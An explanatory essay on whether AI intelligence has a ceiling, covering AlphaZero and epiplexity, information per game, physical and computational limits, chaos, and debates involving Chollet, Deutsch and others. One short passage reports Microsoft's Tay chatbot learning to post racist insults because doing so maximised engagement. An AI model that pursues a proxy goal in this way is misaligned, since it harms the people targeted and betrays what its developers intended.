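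In another experiment with rule 54, models predicted the row after 64 steps. Those that predicted it directly learned more structure as computing power increased. Past a certain point, models that worked out the rows in between did better, and epiplexity suddenly fell. These models had probably learned to run the simple rule itself. Similarly, a chess player with unlimited time could play perfectly with no knowledge of openings, piece values or strategy.

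AlphaZero is one of the examples that led Finzi and colleagues to propose epiplexity. They think it misses the point to say that AlphaZero learned little or nothing, and they distinguish a description of its algorithm from the result of running it for thousands of hours on specialised chips. Their chess experiment used human games from the website Lichess. Some models saw each game's moves and then the final position, while others saw the final position first and had to predict the moves that led to it. The second order was harder and gave higher epiplexity. After some further training, both groups did about equally well at chess puzzles, but the models trained on the harder order were much better at judging which side was ahead.

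This is good evidence that two learners can get different amounts of knowledge from the same facts. The epiplexity estimates are less reliable. Nobody can search all possible programs, so the researchers estimate epiplexity from how neural networks train, and their simpler method typically gives figures several times higher than their more rigorous one. Epiplexity also counts all structure, useful or not. Their proof that high-epiplexity data exist relies on a standard assumption from cryptography and guarantees only that epiplexity can grow with the logarithm of the size of the data, which is about 20 for a million bits. The evidence that learners can gain much more than this comes from experiments.

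### How many bits does a game provide?

A chess game has three possible results, so its result carries at most log₂ 3 (about 1.58) bits of information. *AI super-intelligent to play Go, and math?* (Varoquaux, 2025) reports that AlphaZero played tens of millions of games against itself. The results of 50 million chess games would carry at most about 79 million bits, or 10 megabytes.

Game results carry less information when most games end the same way. In AlphaZero's 1,000-game match against Stockfish, 839 games were draws, so the average result carried only 0.67 bits. And if White wins after 50 moves, the result alone doesn't show which of those moves were good.

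AlphaZero's search gives the network much more detailed feedback, because it provides a target for every move. In a position with 32 legal moves, picking out the best one takes up to log₂ 32 = 5 bits. If the two players make 100 such moves in total, that comes to up to 500 bits per game, over 300 times as much as the result provides. The actual targets can hold even more, because they give a probability for every legal move.

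How much the network learns from a target depends on how far the search disagrees with it. In the earlier example, the search changed the probabilities of two moves from 0.7 and 0.3 to 0.25 and 0.75. The size of that correction is:

0.75 × log₂(0.75 / 0.3) + 0.25 × log₂(0.25 / 0.7) ≈ 0.62 bits

If the search's result had matched the network's, the correction would have been zero. The more rigorous of the two methods for estimating epiplexity adds up such corrections over a whole training run in which a "student" model learns from a "teacher". In AlphaZero, the search can act as the teacher, even though it relies on the student's network, because it does far more computing than the network alone.

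These counts limit the feedback from a given number of games, but not how well AlphaZero can eventually play, because it can always play more games or search longer.

### Does Go have an "intelligence capacity"?

Zhang, Chen and Peng (2018), in *The Entropy of Artificial Intelligence and a Case Study of AlphaZero*, tried to calculate an upper limit on intelligence from Shannon's theory. Shannon showed that every communication channel, such as a telephone line, has a capacity, the most information it can carry. Zhang and colleagues treated the board as a channel through which each player learns about the other's strategy. They defined a task's "intelligence capacity" as the most information an agent can extract from its environment, and suggested that this indicates the highest possible level of intelligence for the task.

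A Go board has 361 points, which players could fill in 361! different orders (361 × 360 × 359 and so on, down to 1). Zhang and colleagues therefore put the capacity of Go at:

log₂(361!) ≈ 2,552 bits

That is 319 bytes, about enough for three sentences of English. It can't be the limit on a player's knowledge, because a strong player has to know how to respond in a vast number of games, while 2,552 bits is roughly enough to record one. The number of bits in a game doesn't measure skill either. Two players moving at random would produce games with more information than two champions would, because random moves are harder to predict.

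The figure is also wrong as a count of positions or games. Each point is empty, black or white, so there are at most 3³⁶¹ positions, and about 572 bits are enough to identify any of them. Games can last longer than 361 moves, because captures free up points for new stones. Zhang and colleagues illustrate their theory with example curves rather than measurements of AlphaZero. They are right that a finite game has a limit, but the limit is perfect play, and we can't calculate from the board's capacity how far perfect play is above human play.

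### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero learned

If self-play produces real knowledge about chess, people should be able to learn some of it. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues tested this in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) with four of the world's best players: Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave.

The researchers first looked for concepts inside AlphaZero's network. They selected positions where two late versions of the program, 75 Elo points apart, chose different moves. In each position, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero's search chose with lines it rejected, and looked for a pattern of network activity that was consistently stronger in one kind of line than in the other. They treated each pattern as a possible concept.

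They then tested whether each concept was teachable. They trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated the concept and checked whether it improved on new examples. This eliminated 97.6 per cent of the concepts. To remove ideas that people already used, they checked whether patterns from AlphaZero's games could reproduce the concept more accurately than patterns from human games. This eliminated 27.1 per cent of the rest, leaving about 17 of every 1,000 candidates.

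Each grandmaster tried to solve puzzles based on three or four of these concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. The counts below are calculated from the researchers' reported percentages and the number of puzzles at each stage.

| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% (0 of 12) | 42% (5 of 12) |
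| 2 | 33% (4 of 12) | 58% (7 of 12) |
| 3 | 25% (3 of 12) | 42% (5 of 12) |
| 4 | 38% (6 of 16) | 44% (7 of 16) |

Together they solved 13 of 52 puzzles before the lesson and 24 of 52 after it. In one of the first puzzles, a grandmaster moved a bishop directly to a natural square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move, then retreated it to that square. The pawn move weakened the position around Black's king, so in one line of play White could later give up the queen for less valuable pieces and still be better. Strong players already knew how to provoke a pawn move like this, but the researchers thought the planned queen sacrifice might be new.

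The improvement is encouraging, but it amounts to 11 puzzles. The study had no comparison group of grandmasters who practised without seeing AlphaZero's solutions, and the second set of puzzles may have been easier. The players might also have learned to guess what AlphaZero would do in general, rather than the particular concepts. The scoring may have hidden some learning too, because grandmasters often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes and then chose another. The researchers became slightly more cautious, changing their claim that the results "show" an improvement in the preprint to "suggest" in the journal version, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025).

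Even so, the study suggests that part of AlphaZero's advantage is knowledge that people can understand. People had known the rules of chess for centuries, yet former and current world champions found ideas in AlphaZero's play that they called new. Another part is its ability to calculate many more variations than a person can, which people can't learn.

### Which subjects resemble a game?

Self-play works in chess because a computer can apply the rules exactly and tell who has won. Varoquaux points out that mathematics is similar. A language model can propose steps in a proof and learn from those that a proof checker accepts. DeepMind's AlphaProof reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad this way in July 2024. Varoquaux suggested in February 2025 that further progress might lead to superhuman AI in mathematics.

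Like the rules of chess, the axioms of mathematics fix the answers to many questions that nobody has worked out. But mathematics as a whole has no equivalent of perfect play, because there are always more theorems to prove. A proof checker also provides a weaker goal than winning does, because it tests whether a proof is valid, not whether the theorem is important.

Self-play can work even when some information is hidden. In poker, players can't see each other's cards, yet in January 2017 a program called Libratus beat four professionals over 20 days and finished $1.7 million ahead. Quanta Magazine's *Why Artificial Intelligence Like AlphaZero Has Trouble With the Real World* (2018) describes Libratus as having learned by playing against itself. It could practise this way because the rules of poker specify every card in the pack and every legal bet, even though each deal is unpredictable.

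Most real-world tasks don't come with a complete set of rules, as games do. The robotics researcher Chelsea Finn told Quanta Magazine that the successes in games all came in settings "where you can perfectly simulate the world". A simulation can teach a robot arm basic physics, but it misses details of how surfaces feel and behave on contact, so the robot needs real practice to screw on a bottle cap. A simulated road may leave out a bird flying straight at a car's camera. No amount of practice in a simulator will reveal something that the engineers left out and that doesn't follow from what they included.

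The data-processing inequality implies that computation on existing data cannot add information about the world that the data lack. Suppose a new drug damages the liver in one patient in 500, and nothing in the existing data points to this. A medical AI could run simulated trials based on those data for years without discovering the risk, but a real trial with enough patients could reveal it. Similarly, physicists can calculate what a theory predicts for an experiment, but if two theories fit all existing observations equally well, only a new observation can show which one is wrong. Economists and politicians also have to consider that people may change their behaviour in response to a policy.

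Some scientific questions are more like chess than these examples. Chemists know the rules of protein folding roughly well enough to calculate particular cases, but a protein has far too many possible shapes to check them all. More computing could therefore answer some questions about proteins without any new facts. Whether a question needs new facts depends on whether its answer follows from what people already know, and a single subject such as medicine contains both kinds of question.

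Clear goals are also rare outside games. Microsoft designed its 2016 chatbot Tay to engage people on Twitter, and it was soon posting racist insults. The computer scientist Pedro Domingos told Quanta Magazine that Tay had learned that this was the best way to maximise engagement. More practice at the wrong goal would only have reinforced the behaviour.

### Can language models create their own training data?

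Finzi and colleagues reject the argument that language models are limited to the abilities of the people who wrote their training text. They quote an example from the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever, in which a model reads a murder mystery and has to predict the murderer's name just before the book reveals it. The author may have chosen the murderer first and added clues afterwards, without ever solving a crime. To predict the name from the clues, the model needs a detective's skill, which the author didn't have to use.

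The researchers demonstrated the same effect with sequences built from eight symbols. A program generated each sequence using a table of the probabilities that each symbol would follow another. The researchers showed a model only part of the table and trained it to predict the sequence. Models learned to look up the probabilities they could see and to estimate the missing ones from the symbols so far, although the program that generated the data had never estimated anything. Epiplexity was higher when the researchers hid part of the table than when they hid all or none of it.

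So human text doesn't automatically limit a model to human skills, though this small experiment doesn't show how far beyond them a model can get. A fixed collection of text does have a limit of its own. For data that follow the usual scaling laws, Finzi and colleagues estimate that even with unlimited computing, the structure a model can extract grows only as:

*S* ∝ *D*^(1 − *β*)

Here *D* is the amount of data and *β* measures how quickly errors fall as data increase. If *β* were 0.3, ten times as much data would raise the limit about fivefold. Once a model approached the limit, more computing would improve it little, and developers would need more data.

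Genewein and colleagues think developers may be able to overcome a shortage of high-quality data fairly smoothly by training models on data that the models generate as they act in simulations and the real world. They offer this as a possibility, not a measured result. Whether such training keeps helping or levels off should depend on how the model gets its tasks and who or what checks its answers.

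In self-play, the difficulty adjusts automatically because a program's opponent is a copy of itself. Sutskever points out that when the program discovers something new, the opponent immediately uses it too. A language model that sets its own mathematics problems has no such opponent. If a checker marks each answer right or wrong, each mark provides one bit of information when the model succeeds half the time, but only 0.08 bits when it succeeds 99 per cent or 1 per cent of the time. The model therefore has to keep inventing problems that are hard but not too hard, or its progress will slow even though there is plenty of mathematics left to learn.

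Without a checker, developers could ask a model the same question many times and train it on the most common answer. This can work well when the mistakes are independent. If a model is right 60 per cent of the time on a yes-or-no question, the majority answer from 101 attempts will be right about 98 per cent of the time. But if it is right only 40 per cent of the time, perhaps because its training text contains a popular myth, the majority answer will be wrong about 98 per cent of the time, and training on it will strengthen the mistake. In both cases the model stops learning once it always gives the same answer, and it would need outside evidence to correct the myth.

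## What do physics, computation and chaos rule out?

Some limits apply to any intelligence, regardless of its design or how much data it has. They matter to the dispute about a ceiling only if machines could reach them. Some are so far above human performance that they may never affect any machine, but human experts have almost reached others.

### Physical limits on computing

In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, argued that erasing information always releases heat. A memory cell that might have held 0 or 1 ends up holding 0, and the lost uncertainty has to reappear as disorder in the surroundings. The minimum cost is:

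energy per erased bit = *k* × *T* × ln 2

Here *k* is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin) and *T* is the temperature. At body temperature, 310 kelvin, erasing a bit takes at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. The human brain runs on about 20 watts, or 20 joules a second, which is enough to erase roughly 7 × 10²¹ bits a second at that minimum.

In a 2020 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Joseph Carlsmith concluded that 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations a second would probably be enough to match the brain's abilities. Many of the estimates he reviewed were between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷. The Landauer figure is 7 million times his central estimate, but it is a count of bit erasures, and an ordinary chip may erase hundreds or thousands of bits when it multiplies two numbers. At 1,000 erasures per operation, 20 watts would allow 7 × 10¹⁸ operations a second, which is 7,000 times Carlsmith's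 central estimate and about 70 times the upper figure of 10¹⁷.

Landauer's limit also leaves two ways to do more computing. A computer that could run every step backwards would erase almost nothing, so in principle it could use much less energy. A machine can also use more power than the brain's 20 watts. A one-gigawatt data centre uses as much power as 50 million brains.

Other physical limits are even further away. Bremermann's limit is the highest rate at which a given mass can process information, and the Bekenstein bound is the most information that can fit in a region of a given size and energy. The figures here are for a machine with the mass and volume of a brain.

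| Limit | Most that physics allows | Human brain, roughly |
|---|---|---|
| Bremermann's limit | 2 × 10⁵⁰ bits a second | 10¹⁵ operations a second |
| Bekenstein bound | 2.6 × 10⁴² bits | 10¹⁵ bits, at 10 bits per synapse |
| Speed of light | 0.5 nanoseconds to cross 15 cm | 1.5 milliseconds along a fast nerve fibre |

No one knows how to build a machine that comes close to either of the first two limits. A machine at Bremermann's limit would have to use all the energy in its mass to compute, so it would resemble a nuclear explosion more than a computer.

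The speed of light matters sooner, because it limits how large a machine can be and still work as a unit. Even at that speed, a signal would take about 43 milliseconds to pass straight through the Earth, long enough for a processor running at 3 billion cycles a second to complete about 130 million cycles. A planet-sized computer would therefore have to be more like an organisation than a single brain, with many parts working separately and exchanging results.

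### Questions that no program can settle

Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine, for every possible program, whether it will eventually stop. Suppose someone wrote such a program, *H*. A programmer could write a program, *D*, that runs *H* on *D*'s own code. If *H* predicts that *D* will stop, *D* runs forever, and if *H* predicts that *D* will run forever, *D* stops. *H* is wrong about *D* either way, so *H* can't exist. Mathematicians call a problem undecidable if no program can solve every case of it.

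Kurt Gödel had already found a similar limit on proof. If a consistent set of axioms covers basic arithmetic and a program can list the axioms, then some statements can be neither proved nor disproved from them.

Neither result limits intelligence to just above the human level. Turing proved that no single method can determine whether every program will stop, but programmers often show that a particular program will, and a superintelligence could do so for many more. The limit seems to apply to people too. Genewein and colleagues mention Roger Penrose's proposal that consciousness may depend on physics that no computer can simulate, but the usual assumption is that a computer could simulate any physical process, including a brain.

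### Hard problems with good answers

Many problems have a definite answer that a computer could find only after an impractically long search. A travelling salesman who wants the shortest round trip through 10 cities has 181,440 routes to choose from. With 20 cities, there are about 6 × 10¹⁶.

P is the set of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve fast, meaning in a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. NP is the set of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can check the evidence for a "yes" fast. "Is there a round trip of under 1,000 km that visits all these cities?" is in NP, because a computer can quickly add up the distances on a proposed route. It is also one of the hardest problems in NP, because a fast method for every case of it could be used to solve every other problem in NP fast. Problems at least this hard are called NP-hard. Most researchers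 believe that no fast method exists for solving every case of an NP-hard problem, but nobody has proved it.

If a method takes 2ⁿ steps for a problem of size *n*, a computer 1,000 times faster can handle problems only about 10 units larger in the same time. In *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016), the AI researcher Toby Walsh argues that computational complexity may be a fundamental limit on AI, because even exponential growth in computing power is not enough to solve some problems. He also gives the main reason for caution about this argument, which is that complexity results are mostly about the worst cases, and much of AI consists of shortcuts that work well in practice.

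Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* reports that in March 2003 Keld Helsgaun found a route through 24,978 places in Sweden that was 855,597 units long. By June researchers had shown that no route could be shorter than 855,528, so even a perfect planner could not have shortened Helsgaun's by a hundredth of 1 per cent. In May 2004 they finished proving that his route was the shortest, after computations that would have taken one machine about 85 years. Even a superintelligence couldn't have found a shorter route, though it might have found the proof sooner.

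Good approximations aren't always possible, however. In the 3-SAT problem, each condition names three switches and requires at least one of them to be in a stated position. Setting the switches at random meets seven-eighths of the conditions on average, because a condition fails only if all three of its switches are wrong. Johan Håstad proved that if P and NP are different, no fast method can guarantee noticeably more than seven-eighths, even when every condition can be met. This supports Walsh's claim that even a superhuman intelligence couldn't find good approximate solutions to some problems. But Håstad's result is also about worst cases, and programs routinely solve large 3-SAT problems that come up in practice.

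### How AI has changed the known limits

Some supposed limits are only conjectures, and AI has apparently disproved one. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed the exponential time hypothesis, which holds that any method for 3-SAT with *n* switches takes at least 2^(*cn*) steps in the worst case, for some fixed *c* above zero. In October 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that this is false. Its method takes roughly this many steps:

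2^(*C* × *n* × log log *n* / √(log *n*)), where *C* is a constant

In Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), the computer scientist Lance Fortnow thought it safe to assume that the hypothesis was false, though he hadn't checked the proof himself. Anthropic released its own paper, and two other researchers posted simpler proofs. Impagliazzo, Paturi and Ryan Williams are leading an independent examination.

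The practical effect may be small. If *C* were 1 and the logarithms were to base 2, the exponent for a million switches would fall only from 1,000,000 to about 967,000. Fortnow adds that the method offers nothing new for the travelling salesman problem, because translating that problem into 3-SAT adds too many switches.

AI has also helped to establish limits. In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, Scott Aaronson (2026) describes two results that OpenAI released in November. One is about multiplying matrices (tables of numbers), which takes up most of the computing in neural networks. The school method takes about *n*³ steps to multiply two *n*-by-*n* tables. Researchers had reduced the exponent from 3 to about 2.371 by 2024, and OpenAI claims to have proved that the lowest possible exponent is exactly 9/4, or 2.25. For tables with 1,000 rows and columns, ignoring constant factors,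 the school method takes 1 billion steps, the best human method takes about 13 million, and a method at the claimed limit would take about 5.6 million.

The other result concerns the Fourier transform, a calculation that splits a signal into its frequencies. For a million data points, the best possible method would be only about four or five times better than one from the 1960s, again ignoring constant factors. If these proofs are right, people had already found close to the best possible methods for two important problems. Aaronson, a complexity theorist, assumes that proofs from OpenAI and Anthropic are correct unless he learns otherwise, though he thinks people may take years to understand them.

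On 23 November both companies also released proofs that VP and VNP, the algebraic counterparts of P and NP, are different. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, writes that researchers had long considered this a warm-up for proving that P and NP are different. Whether they are remains an open question, but he now feels that a proof that they are different "is not far".

In *The Singularity May Be Near*, a reply to Walsh, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2017) argues that most complexity limits apply only to current models of computation, and that quantum computers or some undiscovered kind of machine could avoid them. This is too optimistic about quantum computers. They can factor large numbers exponentially faster than any known method on an ordinary computer, but only by exploiting a pattern in the problem. For a search with no such pattern, the best quantum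 method reduces 2ⁿ steps to about 2^(*n*/2), which is still exponential.

A recent result strengthens this objection. Root.cz's *Důkaz významné matematické domněnky o kvantových počítačích nalezen s pomocí AI* reports that on 6 November 2026 the company Physical Superintelligence announced a proof of a conjecture by Aaronson and Andris Ambainis. The conjecture implies that quantum computers can't give an exponential speed-up on problems without special structure, at least when speed is measured by how many times the computer consults its input. An AI system found the proof within three days. The proof has been checked in Lean but not yet peer reviewed.

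### Chaos and prediction

A system is chaotic if tiny differences in its starting state grow exponentially. If *δ*₀ is the error in the first measurement, the error after time *t* is about:

*δ* = *δ*₀ × e^(*t*/*τ*)

Here *τ* is the error-growth time, in which errors become about 2.7 times larger. A forecast becomes useless when the error reaches some size *Δ*, which happens at:

*t* = *τ* × ln(*Δ*/*δ*₀)

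Measuring 1,000 times more precisely therefore extends the forecast by about 7 error-growth times (ln 1,000 ≈ 7). If the error-growth time *τ* is one day, that adds about a week, and another thousandfold improvement in precision adds only one more week.

Heninger (2023), in *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, works out an example for AI Impacts. A ball bounces between three discs, each with a radius *R* of 2 cm, with gaps *L* of 5 cm between them. Suppose the ball's path is off by a small distance *d*. It hits the curved edge at a slightly different point, where the surface is at an angle that differs by at least *d*/*R*. Reflection doubles the difference in angle, so by the time the ball has crossed the gap, the error is at least:

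2*L*/*R* × *d* = 5*d*

Every bounce multiplies the error by at least five, so even a much more precise launch adds only a few bounces before the error exceeds the radius of a disc.

| Error at launch | Bounces until the error exceeds 2 cm |
|---|---|
| 1 millimetre | 2 |
| 1 micrometre | 7 |
| 1 nanometre | 11 |
| 0.1 nanometres (about one atom) | 12 |

Heisenberg's uncertainty principle prevents anyone from doing much better than the last row, because fixing the ball's position more precisely makes its speed less certain. Heninger ignores friction and the slope of the table and assumes a perfect launch speed and perfect discs, so a real game would be harder to predict. A launcher accurate to a micrometre would let someone predict about seven bounces. Making it 10,000 times more accurate would add only five more, however intelligent its designer was.

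AI Impacts' *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* gives two reasons why intelligence above the human level can make little difference to a task. People may already do the task almost perfectly, as with noughts and crosses, or the task may be so hard that no one can do it well, as with predicting the fifteenth bounce.

But people can play pinball well without predicting everything the ball does. Heninger points out that professionals avoid the discs as much as they can, catching the ball with the flippers and aiming it up a ramp that scores points and returns it to them. A reader commenting on *Superintelligence is not omniscience* makes the same point about the weather. People try to forecast it, but they also develop ways of coping with whatever happens. *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* accepts that weather forecasts can't go beyond about two weeks, but argues that an AI could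 still outsmart people.

This reply is right about any task where the player can keep watching and correcting. A sailor doesn't need to know next week's waves to cross an ocean. The same sensitivity that ruins a forecast can help with control, because a small push at the right moment has a large effect later. But control requires frequent, accurate measurements and the ability to act in time, and no one has these for a whole economy or the global atmosphere.

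AI Impacts also describes an argument by Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman that extreme intelligence helps more with short-term goals than with long-term ones. Detailed prediction is possible over short periods, but over long ones even the best planner has to rely on rules of thumb. If so, a superintelligence might easily beat a stock trader over the next minute but do only slightly better than a good chief executive over ten years. However, long-term plans consist of many short-term decisions, which weakens the argument. A chief executive who made slightly better decisions each week, and changed the plan as news arrived, could be far ahead after ten years without having predicted at the start what the tenth year would be like.

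### Experiments and construction take time

A faster mind can't speed up the rest of the world. Genewein and colleagues note that experiments on systems that no one can simulate precisely enough, such as living organisms and societies, have to run in real time. Building things also takes time, energy and materials.

Suppose a project takes ten years, with six years of thinking and four of waiting for experiments. If an AI thinks *s* times faster, the project takes:

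4 + 6/*s* years

An AI that thinks 10 times faster finishes in 4.6 years, and one that thinks 1,000 times faster finishes in just over four. Faster thinking alone can't make this project more than 2.5 times faster, because the four years of waiting remain. Mathematics has no such waiting time, which helps explain how OpenAI's agents could produce their Navier–Stokes proof in about 88 hours.

A more intelligent system could also reduce the four years. It might choose better experiments and so need fewer of them, run several at once, or find an early sign in the blood that predicts a result doctors would otherwise wait years to see. But confirming that the sign was reliable might itself take years. The same kind of delay affects AI that improves AI because, as Ord argues, each round of improvement takes some physical time.

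### How much do the limits matter?

Walsh argues against the idea of runaway growth in machine intelligence, though in 2016 he expected AI to become superhuman within 30 or 40 years. He says any thinking machine must obey physical limits, and that further limits may emerge from the complexity of intelligence itself. His example is Dunbar's number, a limit of between 100 and 250 stable relationships in human social groups. He sees no reason to think either that people are near the limits of intelligence or that the limits are far above us.

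Yampolskiy had made many of the same arguments in 2015. In his reply, he agrees that limits exist but says they may be so far away that no one will ever reach them. He also thinks undecidable problems are irrelevant, because a system can be superintelligent without solving them and there are plenty of solvable problems at every level of difficulty.

Yampolskiy has the better argument on physics. Walsh himself says that an electronic or quantum machine would probably have much higher limits than a brain, and the figures for speed and memory support this. Dunbar's number is weak evidence for a general limit. It comes from a correlation between group size and brain size in primates, so a larger brain would presumably have a higher limit. Yampolskiy also speculates that physical constants might change quickly enough to keep moving the limits, but his argument doesn't depend on this.

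Walsh's caution is more convincing for particular tasks. Nobody can improve on the shortest route through Sweden, and no amount of intelligence will predict a pinball's fifteenth bounce. People can already get close to these limits, and even a machine far from every physical limit would face them. Physics, computation and chaos therefore rule out a system that knows everything or can do anything, but they leave enormous room to outperform people at some tasks and almost none at others.

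These limits are much less useful for judging the feats that people hope for or fear. Genewein and colleagues admit that their list doesn't make it easy to predict whether a superintelligence could cure ageing, simulate a whole human brain or restore the climate and biodiversity of pre-industrial times. No known law of physics rules out a cure for ageing, since a body can use energy from food to repair itself. But that doesn't mean a cure exists, or that anyone could find it without decades of trials. Some lost biodiversity may be impossible to restore, because even a superintelligence would have no way to recover an extinct animal's exact genome if no trace of its DNA survives.

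## Are humans already close to the limit?

Physics allows computers far more powerful than the brain, but more computing power may not produce much better thinking. François Chollet believes that smart people already learn almost as efficiently as anything could. David Deutsch holds that people can in principle understand anything that any mind can. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that in some important tasks, most of the errors experts still make are due to chance. If they are right, machines may be faster, cheaper and more numerous than people without being much more intelligent.

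### Making the ball rounder

Chollet measures intelligence by how efficiently a system learns new skills. In a later post, quoted in Towell's *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*, he calls intelligence "a conversion ratio, with an optimality bound". He thinks improving it is more like "making the ball rounder" than building a taller tower, since polishing a nearly spherical ball hardly changes it. He complains that people instead imagine intelligence as something like height, with no upper limit, and expect future AI to have an IQ of 10,000.

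He is right about the IQ of 10,000. Modern IQ scores show how someone ranks among other people, on a scale with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. About one person in 740 scores above 145. According to a forum comment, *it's not even clear what it would mean to be a 300-IQ human*, a score of 300 would mean being smarter than all but about one in 10⁴⁰ people. Only about 10¹¹ people have ever lived, so no test could identify such a person.

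People who expect machines to far surpass us can accept that intelligence isn't one simple quantity. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who think superintelligence would probably kill everyone, agree with this in *Is “intelligence” a simple scalar quantity?*, but they still think there are levels that AI hasn't reached.

Even if learning efficiency has an upper limit, people could be close to it or far below it, and Chollet's definition is compatible with either. Suppose the best possible learner needs 10 moves to work out a new game. If a person needs 12, a machine could be at most 1.2 times as efficient as the person, but if a person needs 200, it could be up to 20 times as efficient.

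Towell accepts that people are close to the limit on this measure, partly because they score about 85 per cent on Chollet's ARC puzzles while AI scores much lower. That evidence is out of date, because AI now scores above 85 per cent on the original puzzles. On the ARC-AGI-3 games, GPT-6 Astra needed about half as many actions as the human baseline. If only actions counted, typical human players would be at most about halfway to the limit on those games.

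Chollet could reply that Astra's training should count as experience too. Children hear perhaps 100 million words by their early teens, while developers train leading models on more than 10 trillion, about 100,000 times as many. This is a strong argument that people learn language more efficiently than current AI, but the best possible learner might need far fewer words than a child.

Towell's own objection to Chollet relies on the "no free lunch" theorem, under which no learning method is best for every problem. Human intelligence would then be near the limit only on the kinds of problems that evolution tested. Chollet had used the same theorem in a 2017 essay against the idea of an intelligence explosion. Yudkowsky replied in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017) that the real world is full of regularities, so one brain can be better than another in a very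 wide range of settings. Human brains, for example, work well even on the Moon, where none of our ancestors had to survive.

This answer weakens both Towell's objection and Chollet's essay, because it shows that a mind can be good at things evolution never tested. It also gives a reason to expect that intelligence can exceed the human level. If human brains can be better than chimpanzee brains at almost every task, some other design might be better than ours at almost every task, and the theorem doesn't rule that out.

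### Can people understand anything?

In *The Beginning of Infinity*, Deutsch calls people "universal explainers". His argument resembles the principle in computer science that any general-purpose computer can run any program that another computer can, given enough time and memory. Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, explains a physical version of this principle that Deutsch helped to develop. Under this version, a Turing machine, Alan Turing's simple model of a computer, can calculate anything that any physical process can. Even a machine that exploited black holes could only reach the same answers in fewer steps.

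A person with enough paper and time can carry out every step of a Turing machine, so a superintelligence couldn't calculate anything that a person couldn't also calculate in principle. Deutsch makes a similar claim about understanding. If an explanation is too long for someone to remember or work through, the person lacks memory or speed, and technology can supply both. He sees no reason to believe that understanding an explanation could require some other quality of mind that people can never have.

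However, some tasks that a person could do in principle would take far longer than a lifetime. Suppose a language model does a trillion calculations to produce one word. A person doing one calculation per second without stopping would need about 32,000 years to produce the same word. This is a difference in speed, but it is too large for any person to make up.

The step from calculating to understanding is also uncertain. Someone could follow a program's instructions perfectly for 32,000 years and have no idea what the word was about. Deutsch's argument depends on people always being able to break an explanation into parts small enough to grasp, and then grasp the whole. Quantum mechanics is good evidence that they can, since people learned to understand it even though it has nothing to do with how our ancestors lived. But if there were things people couldn't understand, they might never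 find out what they were missing.

Towell thinks working memory imposes a limit of this kind. People can consider only about seven items at once. A notebook can store 500 variables, but its owner still has to think about them a few at a time, and would miss a pattern that involves them all.

This isn't true of every such pattern. Suppose a lamp lights when an odd number of 500 switches are on. Knowing the positions of seven switches, or even 499, doesn't help predict whether the lamp is lit, yet a child could work it out by going along the whole row and keeping count. Someone who knows the rule can sometimes apply it one step at a time, but finding a rule with hundreds of interacting parts may be much harder.

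Towell's main example is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. A protein's shape depends on interactions between many parts, and biologists had struggled to predict it for decades, even with supercomputers. AlphaFold shows that a machine can find patterns that people hadn't found. It is weaker evidence against Deutsch, because it predicts the shape without explaining how the protein folds, and people designed the program. A machine-made explanation that experts kept failing to grasp would be a better test. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof may provide one, if mathematicians still can't follow it after years of trying.

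### Errors that nobody can avoid

Narayanan and Kapoor make a narrower argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They accept that machines far outperform people at chess, but think few real-world tasks expose human limitations so clearly. They expect many tasks to have a lot of "irreducible error", which comes from randomness in the events themselves, and think human error is already close to that minimum. They predict that AI won't do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections, especially if those people work in teams with simple software. They make the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own interests.

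Forecasters often measure their errors with the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the result, where 1 means the event happened and 0 means it didn't. Lower scores are better. If an event has a true probability *p* and someone forecasts *q*, the average score is:

*p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)²

The first term is the irreducible error, and only the second depends on the forecaster. The scores below are for events with a true probability of 70 per cent.

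| Forecast | Irreducible error | Avoidable error | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.21 | 0.04 | 0.25 |
| 60% | 0.21 | 0.01 | 0.22 |
| 65% | 0.21 | 0.0025 | 0.2125 |
| 70% | 0.21 | 0 | 0.21 |

A good forecaster who says 65 per cent could improve the score by only about 1 per cent, even with perfect judgement.

But the "true probability" depends on what a forecaster can find out. Perhaps half of these events really have a 95 per cent chance of happening and the other half 45 per cent. Someone who can't tell them apart can do no better than forecast 70 per cent for all of them, which scores 0.21. Someone who can tell them apart scores about 0.15. Some of the error that looked irreducible to the first forecaster was therefore due to ignorance. Nobody can observe true probabilities directly, so we discover that some of the error was avoidable only when someone forecasts more accurately.

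### The limits that evolution worked under

The human brain is unlikely to be the best possible thinking machine, because it had to be made of living cells and keep a person alive. It runs on about 20 watts, has to fit through the birth canal, and stops working after a few decades. The forum commenter who discussed IQ suggests that head size, the brain's energy supply and the speed of its chemical signals limit human intelligence. A computer has none of these restrictions.

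Kevin Kelly and Erik Hoel drew on what we know about biological intelligence to argue against fears of superintelligence. *There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive* replies that machines face different constraints from brains. A larger brain makes birth more dangerous and requires more food, while a larger data centre only requires more electricity. Machines have trade-offs too, such as a larger game-playing network taking longer to evaluate each position, but the human brain isn't a reliable guide to where those trade-offs stop further progress.

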